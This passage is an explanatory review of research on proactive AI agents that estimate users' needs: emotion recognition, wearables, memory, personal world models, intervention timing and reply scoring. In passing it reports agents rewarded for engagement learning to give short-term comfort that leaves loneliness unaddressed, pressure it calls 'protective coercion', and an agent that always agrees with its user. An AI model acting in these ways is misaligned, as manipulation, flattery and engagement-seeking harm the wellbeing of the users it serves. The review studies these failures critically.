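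*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) supports the critics. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. A vision program estimated their emotions from their faces, a GPT-4 model estimated them from their words, and the participants reported how they had felt. The vision program matched the self-reports 23.8% of the time, counting only emotions it could recognise, which works out at five matches out of 21. Guessing would have matched 16.7% of the time, or three or four out of 21.

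The program labelled 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, although people mostly reported being happy, calm or attentive. Dragut and colleagues call this the "poker face" effect, in which people talking to a machine look serious even when they are enjoying themselves. The language model did better, with 45% accuracy over a longer list of emotions. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases but usually missed calm and attention. It also confused the emotions in a story with those of the person telling it, so it could label someone fondly recalling a fright as frightened.

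This is a small test of one vision program, and it doesn't refute the idea that strong emotions show on the face. But an agent's users are mostly concentrating on a screen or a robot rather than feeling strong emotions, and this program did worst when people were concentrating. Supporters of face reading often propose combining the face with voice and words, and Dragut and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combinations beat single channels. Their own experiment scored the two channels separately, so it is still unclear whether the face adds anything once an agent has the words. Such doubts helped persuade the EU to ban most emotion recognition from faces and voices in workplaces and schools.

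### Wearables, phones and records

A watch measures the body more directly than a camera does, but its readings need interpretation too. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared watch readings with self-reports from 781 Dutch students, who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered up to four short surveys a day. The readings largely matched the students' reports of sleep, but matched their reports of tiredness less well. For most students, the watch's stress readings had little or no relationship to the stress they reported.

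The word "stress" is part of the problem, because Garmin calculates its stress score from heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between beats, and both pleasure and worry can arouse the body. One study in the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* found that the Garmin score was associated with positive moods but not with agitated negative ones. Other research does find lower heart-rate variability when people feel more stressed, but *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* notes that the effect is often small. In Leiden University's (2025) report on the student study, a researcher argues that wearable data shouldn't be called "objective" because it has measurement errors and gaps like any other data.

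Some studies report much higher figures. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* describes one model that classified chronic stress from social tension with 79% accuracy in 140 healthy women, and another that identified with 69% accuracy whether stress had risen or fallen in 168 office workers. The first model also used facts such as whether a woman smoked. Both models concern lasting stress, so neither result shows that a watch can detect how someone feels at a given moment.

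Phones record movement, location, and when and with whom a person communicates. These records can show that someone has stopped leaving the house, but the reason could be illness, bad weather or remote work. Similarly, fewer messages do not establish that a friendship is failing. The data also involve other people, who have not agreed to let an agent draw conclusions about them. Ding and colleagues describe these uses of phone data but give no figures for how accurately the data reveal feelings or needs.

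Medical, school and work records are better evidence for formal facts such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a deadline, but they can be out of date. A doctor might stop a drug on Monday, the clinic might enter the change on Wednesday, and the agent might receive it on Friday. Until then, the agent would keep reminding the person to take a drug their doctor had told them to stop. A prescription also does not show that the person is taking the drug.

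### What the agent remembers

Much of this evidence only means something in comparison with the past. Ding and colleagues propose seven kinds of memory. For the person who missed a dose, they might hold the following:

| Kind of memory | Example |
|---|---|
| Events | Felt dizzy on Tuesday |
| Stable facts and preferences | Lives alone, dislikes phone calls |
| Changes over time | Has slept less each week since June |
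| Goals and commitments | Wants to walk to the shops unaided |
| Relationships | A daughter helps with appointments |
| Responses to past help | Ignored two reminders but answered a question |
| User control | Asked the agent not to store anything about alcohol |

An agent could learn which kinds of support suit a person from a record of how they responded to past help. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends that agents store people's goals and values as well as their past actions. It also cites research in which people's behaviour drifted away from the preferences they stated at the start of a session, and it advises agents to follow the behaviour. This advice is risky for a needs-based agent, because someone who says they want to stop scrolling at midnight and then scrolls until two may not have changed their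 mind.

An agent's memory has to handle corrections and deletions differently. When a user corrects an inference, Ding and colleagues want the agent to update its picture of the person but keep a record of where the mistaken claim came from, so that it doesn't draw the same conclusion again. Deletion also has to cover what the agent derived from the deleted material. After someone deletes a conversation about a low period, a summary such as "low mood in spring" may remain, along with any adjustment the agent made because of it.

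Agents' actual memories are cruder. Quan and colleagues gave their agent at most 150 words of memory per user. This held up to three recurring themes, the outcomes of earlier suggestions, one line for each of the last four days and the user's two most recent corrections, so a third correction pushed out the first. Twelve of the 19 users said the agent forgot things, and nine described corrections that did not last or said they had eventually stopped correcting it. It treated one user's event from three days earlier as current, and another's occasional activities as habits. Users valued the memory when it worked. One was pleased that the agent remembered a new routine of going to a café after work and recognised it as a good change.

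Some AI companions that track emotions over time track those of the character they play, not the user's. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 21-day test of one such companion, Auri, with 96 young people. Auri remembers what users tell it, but its emotional model represents the energy, mood and twelve drives of its own character. Such a model can make a companion more lifelike without estimating the user's needs.

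### Choosing a memory by need

An agent with thousands of memories has to select a few to use in a reply. The usual method converts the current message and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the memories closest to the message. This works for factual questions, but if a lonely person complains about an exhibition, the agent may retrieve memories of exhibitions when a memory of a friend would help more.

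Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ENPMR-Bench*, test whether agents can choose which memories to use based on a person's needs. They use four of Maslow's five levels, leaving out safety, as categories and don't rely on their disputed order. They worked with experts to match each need to kinds of memory: preferences for physical discomfort; relationships for loneliness; relationships or past successes for low self-esteem; and goals, strengths or past successes for a lack of purpose.

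The test contains 11,846 memories and 1,872 short support conversations in Chinese, all belonging to invented people. Language models wrote the material, and human reviewers checked samples of it. Each conversation has one memory as its right answer.

In one example, a photographer called Lin Xiao feels that nobody at a charity event understood his environmental work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, left to choose for itself, told him that he could turn scrap into masterpieces. When told to reason step by step, it mentioned a little girl at an earlier exhibition who had asked her mother to use fewer plastic bags. When Fu and colleagues supplied the intended memory, it mentioned a professor who admired his approach and suggested talking to him, the only one of the three replies that pointed Lin towards another person.

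Retrieval by similarity did badly. The best of four methods put the intended memory first 9.5% of the time and included it in its top ten 46% of the time. Language models had the easier task of choosing from memories on the same topic, and picked a memory of the expected kind in 49% to 53% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58% or 59%. When the person was lonely, the models also had a consistent bias toward bringing up past successes rather than relationships.

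Replies were rated as more empathetic when the model received the intended memory than when it chose its own. With DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o's empathy score rose from 4.59 to 4.91 out of 5, and the human raters' score rose from 4.23 to 4.63. Some of that gain may come from the test design, because Fu and colleagues generated each conversation around its intended memory. Another memory might have comforted Lin Xiao just as well and would still have counted as a mistake. The results show that a model often fails to follow a rule linking needs to memories, but testing whether the rule is right would require real users.

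### The personal world model

Estimates and memories describe the present and the past. To choose between actions, an agent also needs to predict what each would lead to. Ding and colleagues define the personal world model as a probability distribution, which in slightly simplified notation is:

p(Z′, E′, Y′ | D, Z, C, G, s)

In words, this is how likely various futures are for one person, given what the agent has recorded about them and a particular course of action. The terms before the bar describe the future:

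- Z′ is the person's future state, such as how tired they will be.
- E′ is the set of future events that the agent could observe, such as the person going to bed early.
- Y′ is the set of outcomes that matter, such as wellbeing, safety, progress towards a goal or the ability to manage alone.

The terms after the bar are what the prediction depends on:

- D is the record of past events and the evidence for them.
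- Z is the present state estimate.
- C is the current context, such as the time and place.
- G is the person's goals.
- s is the scenario: what the person does, what the agent does and what else happens.

The agent changes s, keeps everything else fixed and compares the results. To use invented numbers, the runner might have a 60% chance of feeling recovered by evening if the agent suggests stopping, and a 55% chance if it stays silent. Only the five-point difference matters for the choice. A model could forecast the evening fairly well and still get that difference wrong, particularly if the runner usually ignores suggestions.

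The probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. Checking this for one person requires data from many comparable evenings.

*Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes a similar framework but includes surroundings and relationships as part of the person's state. This seems useful for needs such as relatedness, which are hard to forecast without considering how other people will respond.

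Unlike a personal world model, a user profile contains no dynamics. It can record that someone likes running and dislikes advice, but it does not predict what will happen if they are given advice. A digital twin is closer to a personal world model. It is a continually updated digital representation of a person or part of them, such as the heart, and engineers also use twins to simulate and predict. Ding and colleagues regard a faithful twin of a whole person as out of reach. Their model would cover only what an agreed purpose requires, so an agent that helps with exercise might represent the person's fatigue and goals but not their finances.

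### Why prediction is a causal problem

A record of what happened after the agent acted does not show what the action caused. Suppose the agent suggests rest mainly on days when the person already looks worn out. The person will probably feel worse on evenings after a suggestion than on others, and a model trained on this pattern would wrongly predict that suggesting rest makes people tired.

Quan and colleagues' agent offered four kinds of guidance. Valence rose by an average of 0.67 points in sessions where the agent suggested changing the situation, and by 0.37 in sessions where it suggested turning attention elsewhere. These averages are hard to compare because the agent tended to suggest changing the situation when feelings were mild and the problem was within the person's control, and turning attention elsewhere when feelings were strong. When Quan and colleagues averaged the gains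 for each participant and compared the four kinds, they found no detectable difference.

Even the overall improvement is hard to interpret. Mood rose by 1.34 points in sessions that began with a low mood and fell slightly in those that began with a good one. Moods tend to drift back towards normal, so some of the improvement would have happened without the agent. The study had no comparison group to show how much.

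Statisticians distinguish observing an action from making it happen, which they write as do(a). A causal version of the personal world model would estimate p(Y′ | do(a)), the probability of each outcome if the agent took action a regardless of what would normally have prompted it. To estimate this from the person's history, the agent has to know, or be able to rule out, whatever influenced both its past actions and the person's later state. It also needs examples of each action in comparable circumstances. If it has never suggested phoning a friend on a bad evening, the person's history contains no evidence about what that suggestion would do.

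It is still harder to know what would have happened to the same person on the same evening if the agent had acted differently, because nobody can observe both outcomes. Ding and colleagues warn against treating an estimate of an action's usual effect as the answer.

Predictive accuracy alone will not reveal these problems. *Similar Predictive Fit but Different Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that personalised models of brain disorders can predict about equally well while having learned substantially different dynamics. Models with similar predictions for tomorrow if nothing changes may still give different predictions of a treatment's effects. *Physiological World Models for Human State Transitions* (2026) likewise requires evidence from actual interventions before comparing actions.

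Randomising is the most reliable remedy. In a micro-randomised trial, the software randomly chooses, at many separate moments, whether to send a suggestion. In an N-of-1 trial, one person alternates between two options and compares the results. Both suit small actions whose effects fade quickly, such as a reminder to stand up. Neither works for a conversation about leaving a partner, because the person can't repeat it under the other condition. Ding and colleagues also rule out letting an agent experiment freely where the stakes are high.

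Even with randomisation, one person supplies little data. Two rest suggestions a week for ten weeks give the agent only twenty examples to divide between hot and cool days, good and bad nights, and weeks before and after a change of job. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend starting from what is known about people in general and adjusting a few parts to the individual. This is sensible, but a new user's model is then based mostly on other people's data. It will be least accurate for someone who differs from them, and the agent may take a long time to detect the difference.

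### Which parts exist

The parts of this design are at very different stages:

| Part | Built | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating emotion from text | Yes | Against users' self-reports, in everyday use |
| Estimating sleep and stress from a watch | Yes, in consumer products | Against students' self-reports: good for sleep, poor for stress |
| Joining many kinds of evidence into events | In pieces, such as activity recognition | Not as a whole |
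| Remembering across conversations | Yes | In two- and three-week studies |
| Choosing memories by need | As an experiment | On invented people and conversations |
| Predicting how one person's needs will respond to different actions | On paper only | No |

Ding and colleagues call the personal world model an "organizing abstraction" and say that developers would have to validate it separately for each purpose, population and time span. They also distinguish interpreting readings from wearables, as PHIA and Health-LLM do, from learning how a particular person changes. Quan and colleagues' agent chooses an action based on an estimate of the person's current state, without forecasting how that state will change. It rates how strong the feeling is and how much control the person has over the problem, then picks the kind of guidance that psychological research recommends for that combination.

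## Choosing when and how to step in

After estimating how someone is doing, an agent uses an intervention policy to decide what to do. Often it should leave the person alone. Health researchers have mostly studied when a phone should send a prompt, and chatbot developers which reply to give.

### The range of actions

Ding and colleagues list ten kinds of action. For the person who missed a dose, they might look like this:

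| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Inform | Explain what the drug does |
| Remind | Mention that this morning's tablet is still in the box |
| Recommend | Suggest asking a pharmacist about the dizziness |
| Coach | Help the person build a habit of taking it with breakfast |
| Nudge | Suggest keeping the pillbox beside the kettle |
| Reflect | Help the person work out what has put them off the tablets |
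| Coordinate | Message the daughter who helps with appointments |
| Protect | Warn against taking two tablets to catch up |
| Escalate | Refer the case to a nurse |
| Execute | Book an appointment with the doctor |

The agent can also stay silent, ask a question, or do something milder than it had planned. Its options differ in how much they pressure the person, how easily someone can undo them, and how much authority they require. The person can ignore a reminder or cancel an appointment, but they can't take back a message the agent has sent to their daughter. Nudges look mild but need care, because they make one choice easier or more prominent and may not give the person a reason they can examine or dispute.

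### What the agent may do

In Ding and colleagues' design, the agent chooses an action in two stages. It first discards every action that fails a condition on consent, scope, safety, uncertainty, reversibility or the need to involve a human. The remaining actions are called "admissible".

The agent then uses its personal world model to predict how each remaining action would affect several outcomes, such as safety, autonomy and relationships. It drops any action that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Here is how this might work for the missed dose, with invented scores out of ten:

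| Action | Safety | Autonomy | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a second reminder | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Ask why the box is still shut | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Stay silent | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Message the daughter | 10 | 5 | No, the person has not agreed to it |

The question is predicted to be better than the reminder for both safety and autonomy, so the agent rules out the reminder. Silence is worse than the question for safety but better for autonomy, so the agent can't choose between them from the predictions alone. Ding and colleagues require it to choose using a rule the user has approved. This user might have told the agent to ask whenever a missed dose could be dangerous and otherwise to stay silent.

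Checking the conditions first changes the result. If the agent only added up the two scores, it would choose the message to the daughter by 15 points to 14, even though the person had never agreed to it. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, predicted benefit can't make up for missing consent, however large the benefit is.

The proposed rule leaves hard decisions to whoever builds the agent, including how much uncertainty is too much. Ding and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the agent's task. In their view, an agent that handles medication needs well-calibrated estimates of risk and clear points for handing over to a clinician, while one that organises a working day can manage with a rougher model. The conditions can also conflict, and the rule does not specify which should give way. For example, if someone who has forbidden contact with relatives stops responding after a fall, calling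 the relatives might be safer but would go against the person's consent.

### Finding the right moment

In health research, a just-in-time adaptive intervention is an app that adapts its support to a person's changing state. It might use a short survey or a phone's location to detect that someone trying to stop smoking is near a place where they usually smoke, then suggest a way to cope. The person must need help at that moment and be able to take it in. Someone who craves a cigarette during a job interview, for example, needs help but cannot read a message.

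Most of these apps send prepared prompts or exercises rather than hold a conversation, so the evidence is more relevant to an agent's timing than to what it says. The benefits are small overall. *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) combined 23 studies with 2,563 participants and found that people who received the interventions did 0.15 standard deviations better than those in comparison groups. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person with an app did better than about 56% of people in the comparison groups.

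Even this figure does not measure good timing. Only eight of the 23 interventions adapted to the person's momentary state, and the others used simpler triggers such as fixed times of day. Most studies compared people who had an app with people who had no app or a different one, so any benefit could have come from the exercises themselves. Von Lützow and colleagues also rated only one study at low risk of bias.

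A more impressive result has the same problem. *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* tested Quit Sense, an app that learns which situations make a person want to smoke and offers support there. Of the 104 smokers invited to install it, 12 (11.5%) had stopped for six months and confirmed this with a saliva test, compared with 2.9% of those who received only a text message directing them to a health service website. The numbers are small, and this kind of trial can't show whether the app would have worked as well if it had sent its messages at random times.

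To test timing directly, researchers have to randomise when the software steps in. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) describes a micro-randomised trial in which people trying to stop smoking took part for ten days. Up to six times a day, the software randomly sent no prompt, a prompt to try something easy, or one to try something that took more effort.

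The same paper discusses policies that keep some randomness after the trial. A fixed rule might send a prompt whenever estimated craving passes a threshold and never otherwise. A random rule would sometimes send one below the threshold, which the paper suggests could keep people engaged and reinforce healthy behaviour. It would also keep providing the evidence a personal world model needs about how prompts affect someone when craving is low. However, people would receive some messages they do not need.

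### Asking people whether they want help

The most useful timing experiment for a needs-based agent compared ways of detecting need. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, recruited 25 people in Switzerland who had depressive symptoms and were looking for a psychotherapist. Participants answered six short surveys a day about negative feelings, stress, loneliness and repetitive negative thoughts. At each survey, the software randomly applied one of four rules:

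- Send a prompt if distress passed a fixed threshold.
- Send a prompt if distress was unusually high for that person.
- Send a prompt if the person said that talking to someone would help right now.
- Send nothing.

The prompt asked participants what kind of support would help, listed people they had recently been in touch with, and encouraged them to contact one. Participants rated prompts as better timed and more helpful when they had just said they needed support than when their distress scores had triggered the prompt. Prompts that followed a stated need were also more effective at getting people to seek support, although the software sent fewer of them.

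This favours asking over inferring, but part of the result is nearly guaranteed, because someone who has just said that talking would help is likely to find a suggestion to talk well timed. The personal thresholds were also based on only three days of surveys when the prompts began. Asking has drawbacks too, since participants earned up to 250 Swiss francs for answering, and the method misses anyone who needs help but says no.

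Participants sought support after only about a third of well-timed prompts. Lack of time and the feeling that nobody was available seem to have held them back. Distress fell only slightly after prompts, by 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations. An agent may correctly estimate that someone is lonely on a weekday afternoon, but it can't make their friends available if they are at work.

### Why promising timing rules fail

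Much of this research has not yet tested whether the interventions help people. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 just-in-time interventions for habits such as exercise, diet and gambling, and found that 71% of the studies aimed to test whether an intervention was feasible, acceptable or usable. Promising early results often disappear in larger trials. For example, *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert, 2026) notes that observational studies of bipolar disorder report predicting new episodes with over 95% accuracy, but every randomised trial that used phone and sensor data to predict and prevent episodes has failed.

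One reason is chance. A standard set of voice measurements contains 6,552 features. Even if none of them were related to relapse, testing each one at the usual 5% false-positive rate would flag about 328. Another reason is that researchers often analyse a finished study using information that a live system would not have. For example, they might define a bad day as one below the person's average for the full three-month study, but an agent cannot calculate that average on day ten.

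People also stop using the apps. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 trials in which only 34% of users completed the full intervention. Timing matters here because each badly timed prompt may make the next one easier to ignore.

They recommend establishing that an action works within the same person before building a system to time it. Active people have lower blood pressure than inactive people, but exercise raises a person's blood pressure while they do it, so comparing people can suggest the wrong rule for what one person should do at a given moment. One method they favour is to encourage people at random moments to do something, such as take a walk, and then estimate how the walk affected their mood. This assumes that the encouragement affects mood only by leading to the walk, which is reasonable for a plain notification but doubtful for a companion whose message may itself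 be comforting.

### Choosing a reply with a weighted score

A chatbot has a further decision to make at every turn, because it can answer the same message in many ways. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a prototype that tries to be supportive without making people dependent or pushing them around. The name compares it to brain chemicals that adjust how strongly circuits respond without rewiring them. It works in five steps:

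1. Describe the user. The program receives a short text listing the person's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. In the paper's example, a student wants to finish their coursework without burning out, has ruled out all-nighters and prefers encouragement to pressure. The student now writes that they are falling behind and might stay up all night. A small memory adds relevant facts from earlier.
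2. Estimate vulnerability. A small neural network produces a "care signal" between 0 and 1, which is higher for a more vulnerable person.
3. Write candidate replies. A language model writes five. Four use fixed settings. For the fifth, the care signal sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in picking words. The formula is 0.90 − 0.40 × the signal, so a signal of 0.72 gives a temperature of about 0.61.
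4. Score them. Four other small models rate each reply from 1 to 5 for autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness.
5. Pick one. The program combines the ratings into a single number, the utility, and sends the reply with the highest.

The utility is:

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Coercion has the largest weight and supportiveness the smallest. A reply that frightens the student into going to bed should therefore score lower than one that helps them plan the next day, even if both sound caring.

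Manir and Oates compared the full system with the same language model after ordinary training on example replies. On 200 test conversations, the full system's average utility was 3.811 − 2.301 − 1.25 × 1.891 + 0.35 × 3.615 = 0.41, while the baseline's was 0.16. The gain breaks down like this:

| Rating | Baseline | Full system | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.791 | 3.811 | 0.020 |
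| Dependency risk | 2.327 | 2.301 | 0.026 |
| Coercion risk | 2.053 | 1.891 | 0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0.000 |

About four fifths of the gain comes from lower coercion, meaning that the system's replies were less pushy. Only a tenth comes from lower dependency (how likely the replies were to encourage dependence), which fell by about 1%. A version that Manir and Oates trained directly on pairs of better and worse replies did equally well on dependency, scoring 2.299.

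### How far to trust the score

The same four models chose the replies and graded them. If the coercion model wrongly gives low scores to replies with certain wording, the system will pick those replies and then be graded well for them. Human ratings could expose this, but only one person rated the replies, on 24 selected examples, and preferred the full system in 14. Random choice would favour the full system in 14 or more examples slightly more than a quarter of the time.

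Manir and Oates generated the 2,000 conversations from templates, with no real users taking part. Each was built around a problem such as constant reassurance-seeking or overprotection. They also ran the baseline, but not the full system, on ten real support conversations, so the full system's performance on real conversations is unknown.

The care signal is the weakest part. Its correlation with the true vulnerability score was 0.67, but the example description of the student already includes the line "Vulnerability: 0.72". If the other descriptions have the same format, the network only had to recover a number from its input. In real use, a person or another system would have to supply that number, and estimating someone's state is the hard part of the problem.

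It is also unclear why less random wording should help a vulnerable person. Replies written with the care signal and sent without selection scored −0.15, well below the baseline. Manir and Oates attribute the low score to cautious settings that made the replies less varied, but one of the other candidates used a much lower temperature.

They argue that the signal still helps when combined with selection, because selection without it scored only 0.025. This figure is hard to reconcile with the method, because picking the best of several replies that include the baseline's should not produce a lower average than the baseline. The program also chose the care-conditioned reply in only 34 of the 200 conversations. Removing the signal could have lowered the average score by 0.387 points only if those 34 replies beat the next best candidate by more than two points on average.

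Unlike Ding and colleagues' rule, this design only lowers a coercive reply's score, so the reply can still be chosen if its other scores are high enough. The paper's formal version would also exclude any reply whose risk exceeds a limit that depends on the care signal, but its description of the working system's steps omits this check.

### Rewarding engagement in a simulation

Scoring one reply at a time can also miss harms that build up slowly. Each comforting reply at midnight may carry almost no risk of dependence, but a hundred in a row could keep someone from looking for company.

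In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (ICLR 2026), Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate this problem with reinforcement learning agents, which try actions and learn to repeat those that earn rewards. The simulated person's loneliness drifts over time. Short-term comfort relieves it, but repeated comfort adds to a second variable, accumulated harm. One kind of agent earns rewards for engagement and another for long-term wellbeing. The agents rewarded for engagement learned to give immediate relief and left the underlying loneliness no better.

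The simulation provides no evidence about whether repeated comfort harms people, because Adorno and colleagues built that harm into it. It does show that if comfort causes delayed harm, an agent rewarded for engagement can cause that harm without anyone intending it. The engagement reward doesn't measure the harm, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

Changing the reward is harder outside a simulation. A program can read a simulated person's loneliness exactly but can only estimate a real person's, and the estimate may improve just because the person has learned to sound cheerful. As a reward, estimated wellbeing is therefore still a proxy for actual wellbeing, though probably a better one than engagement.

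### A coach that waits to be asked

Another approach is to let people state their own goals and decide when to seek help. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) built such a coach for university students. It runs on an OpenAI language model and begins by asking about the student's studies, personality and ways of coping. It then asks what matters to them in four areas (work or education, relationships, health and personal growth, and leisure) and has them rate from 1 to 7 how closely their recent actions match.

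The student then picks a goal, and the coach helps make it specific. In one example, a student who wants less stress decides to play the guitar for ten minutes every day. The coach asks what would help on busy days, and she decides to keep the guitar near her bed. She can later change the goal, pause it or drop it.

The coach never starts a conversation. Students can connect a calendar, which shows check-ins halfway through and near the end of each goal, at a time of day they prefer. They can also choose how often to receive email reminders. Students therefore make most of the decisions that a just-in-time intervention would base on sensors or surveys. The program does not try to detect distress, but if a student mentions self-harm, it encourages them to seek professional help and points them to a permanent list of services.

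Shah and colleagues tried the coach with 30 students for a week, after screening out anyone with more severe depressive symptoms. Use was compulsory for the first four days and optional for the last three. The students filled in the PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On a scale from 0 to 10, average scores fell by about 0.15 points by day four, then rose by about 0.45 by the end. About 70% of students had a net gain. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this came from the coach and how much from ordinary variation during a week when some students had exams.

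Once use was optional, 11 students continued daily, 11 used the coach less often and eight stopped. Some stopped because they had reached their goals. Others were busy with exams, and several wanted more notifications or spontaneous nudges. The drawback of waiting for students to open the coach is that those under pressure may need it most when they are least likely to open it.

GROW also encourages engagement to some extent. Its dashboard shows a "check-in consistency" score that drops when a student stays away. Shah and colleagues intend the score as a prompt for reflection, but it still presents regular use as a kind of progress. Some students also wanted the coach to push back more, and one complained, "It always agrees with me".

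### Who sets the weights

Each of these designs contains a judgement about what matters most. Manir and Oates state theirs openly: their paper sets the four weights by hand and suggests that future work could learn them from people's preferences or long-term outcomes. Small changes to such numbers can change what a person hears. The paper gives an example in which two candidate replies receive these ratings:

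| | Autonomy support | Dependency risk | Coercion risk | Supportiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer reply | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Plainer reply | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With the published weights, the formula scores the plainer reply 0.9 points higher than the warmer one. If a company raised the weight on supportiveness from 0.35 to 1.5, perhaps because users like warmth, the warmer reply would score higher despite its greater risk of dependency and coercion, and the user would notice only that the chatbot had become friendlier.

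One option is to let users set the weights, as Ding and colleagues do by asking them to approve the final selection rule. Few people know whether they want coercion to count 1.25 times as much as dependency, so it would be better to offer them concrete choices, such as whether the agent may mention an earlier promise or contact a named friend. Even then, most users will probably keep the default settings, so whoever writes the defaults still decides for them. Learning the weights from users' reactions does not solve the problem, because people may reward replies simply because they enjoy them.

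The person using an agent may not be the customer who pays for it. Singh and Von Mammen (2025) explore this in *Adaptive LLM Agents* through fictional stories about a mental-health companion that adjusts its approach to how far someone has accepted their illness. In one, Jonas, an employee with a mood disorder, uses it through his company's wellness programme. Managers see only anonymous statistics, but the company uses them to argue that the programme builds resilience, and staff gradually come to feel expected to take part. The software has the same design as in the other stories, where it helps people at home. An employer who could also adjust the software's weights might favour a quick return to work over recovery.

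### Overriding a present wish

The hardest case for an intervention policy is the student who wants to stay up all night after telling the agent they want no all-nighters. The agent could help plan the night, remind them of what they said, or refuse to help until morning. Refusing would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good.

There is a serious case for it, because the student set the boundary themselves when they were calmer. An agent that always obeys the latest message will let a request made when someone is tired or upset override what they decided earlier. One of Singh and Von Mammen's stories describes a welcome use of pressure. Sara, who has had repeated episodes of depression, keeps a plan for preventing relapse. When warning signs build up over several days, her companion urges her more insistently to use her safety plan, and reminds her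 of trusted friends and that she can seek professional help. If it stopped the first time she said she was fine, it would be of little use to her.

But the student may have changed their mind. The deadline may have moved, or they may have slept all afternoon, and an earlier wish is not more authentic just because it came first. The agent also can't judge this well, because it has only a rough estimate of the student's state, and no agent has yet been shown to predict how a refusal would affect a particular person. The modest results of just-in-time interventions suggest that insisting would usually help only a little, and overruling the student would take away some of their autonomy.

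The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty*. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide. An agent is almost never certain that harm will follow. It is usually guessing at a risk from evidence the person could correct, and it nearly always has time to warn them.

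For the student, this means the agent mentions the boundary once, asks whether it still applies, and then helps with whichever plan the student chooses. The agent should not use fear or guilt, even in a good cause. Manir and Oates call such pressure "protective coercion" and treat it as a failure in its own right. An agent that learned to use it because it worked would be learning to manipulate.

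Stronger action is easier to defend when the person has agreed to it beforehand, as in the consented guidance that Laukkonen and colleagues propose. For example, the student could ask the agent to block their coursework after midnight. Such an agreement has to be specific, and the person must be able to end it, or the agent may be enforcing a wish they no longer have. But if they can cancel it instantly, it won't hold at midnight. A reasonable compromise is to let the student cancel at any time, with effect from the next day.

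Emergencies are different because someone may die while the agent waits for agreement. Even so, the agent's maker should decide in advance who will be told about one. In another of Singh and Von Mammen's stories, a withdrawn 17-year-old called Riya installs the companion at her parents' urging. After she repeatedly mentions hopelessness, a school counselling service receives her profile with a request to consider contacting her. The counsellors may be able to help her, but nothing in the story suggests that Riya knew they would be told.

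## Measuring whether a person is better off over time

Developers of AI agents need to find out whether users are better off months later, but researchers who build emotional-support chatbots have rarely tried. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers on such chatbots and on AI companions, 60 of which built or evaluated a system. Of those 60, 57 aimed mainly to make users feel better in the moment, two aimed to do this and also strengthen users' own abilities, and one aimed to make peer counsellors better at their work. None of the 91 papers measured whether users became more capable or followed them over a long period.

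### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues searched a preprint repository for seven phrases, such as "emotional support conversation" and "AI companion". They found 275 papers from 2019 to July 2026, kept the 228 relevant ones, and drew a random sample spread across the years. Language models coded each paper from its title and abstract. The longest test covered a single reply in 38 papers, a single session in 26 and several sessions in 21. Six papers had no test. Comfort or validation was a method in 59 of the 60 papers that presented a system. Three of the 60 mentioned solving problems, and none mentioned helping people see a situation differently or reconnect with others.

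Abstracts leave a lot out, so a paper that measured coping as a secondary outcome could be wrongly counted as not measuring it. Computer scientists also use the repository more than clinicians do, and clinicians publish many of the trials of mental-health apps elsewhere. The audit is therefore good evidence of what computer scientists think their systems are for, but weaker evidence of what anyone has measured.

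For a second part of the audit, language models coded 300 messages from supporters in ESConv, a collection of conversations that researchers use to build support chatbots. The models classified 43% of the messages as doing something that could build a person's abilities, but about half of those were ordinary suggestions. Only 4% helped the person reinterpret a situation, and 10% encouraged contact with other people. No human checked the coding. The only reported check compared language models with each other on 40 of the messages and found moderate agreement.

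### Passing feelings and lasting capacities

Wang and colleagues propose what they call capability-sustaining emotional dialogue, meaning support that helps now and also preserves or strengthens what people can do for themselves. They describe a user's state at session k as:

s(k) = (e(k), c(k))

Here e is passing emotion and c is a set of four capacities that change more slowly:

- Regulation is the ability to manage emotions in a way that suits the situation.
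- Coping is taking action to deal with a source of stress.
- Autonomy, as in self-determination theory, is making decisions one endorses.
- Social connection is the feeling of belonging and being close to others.

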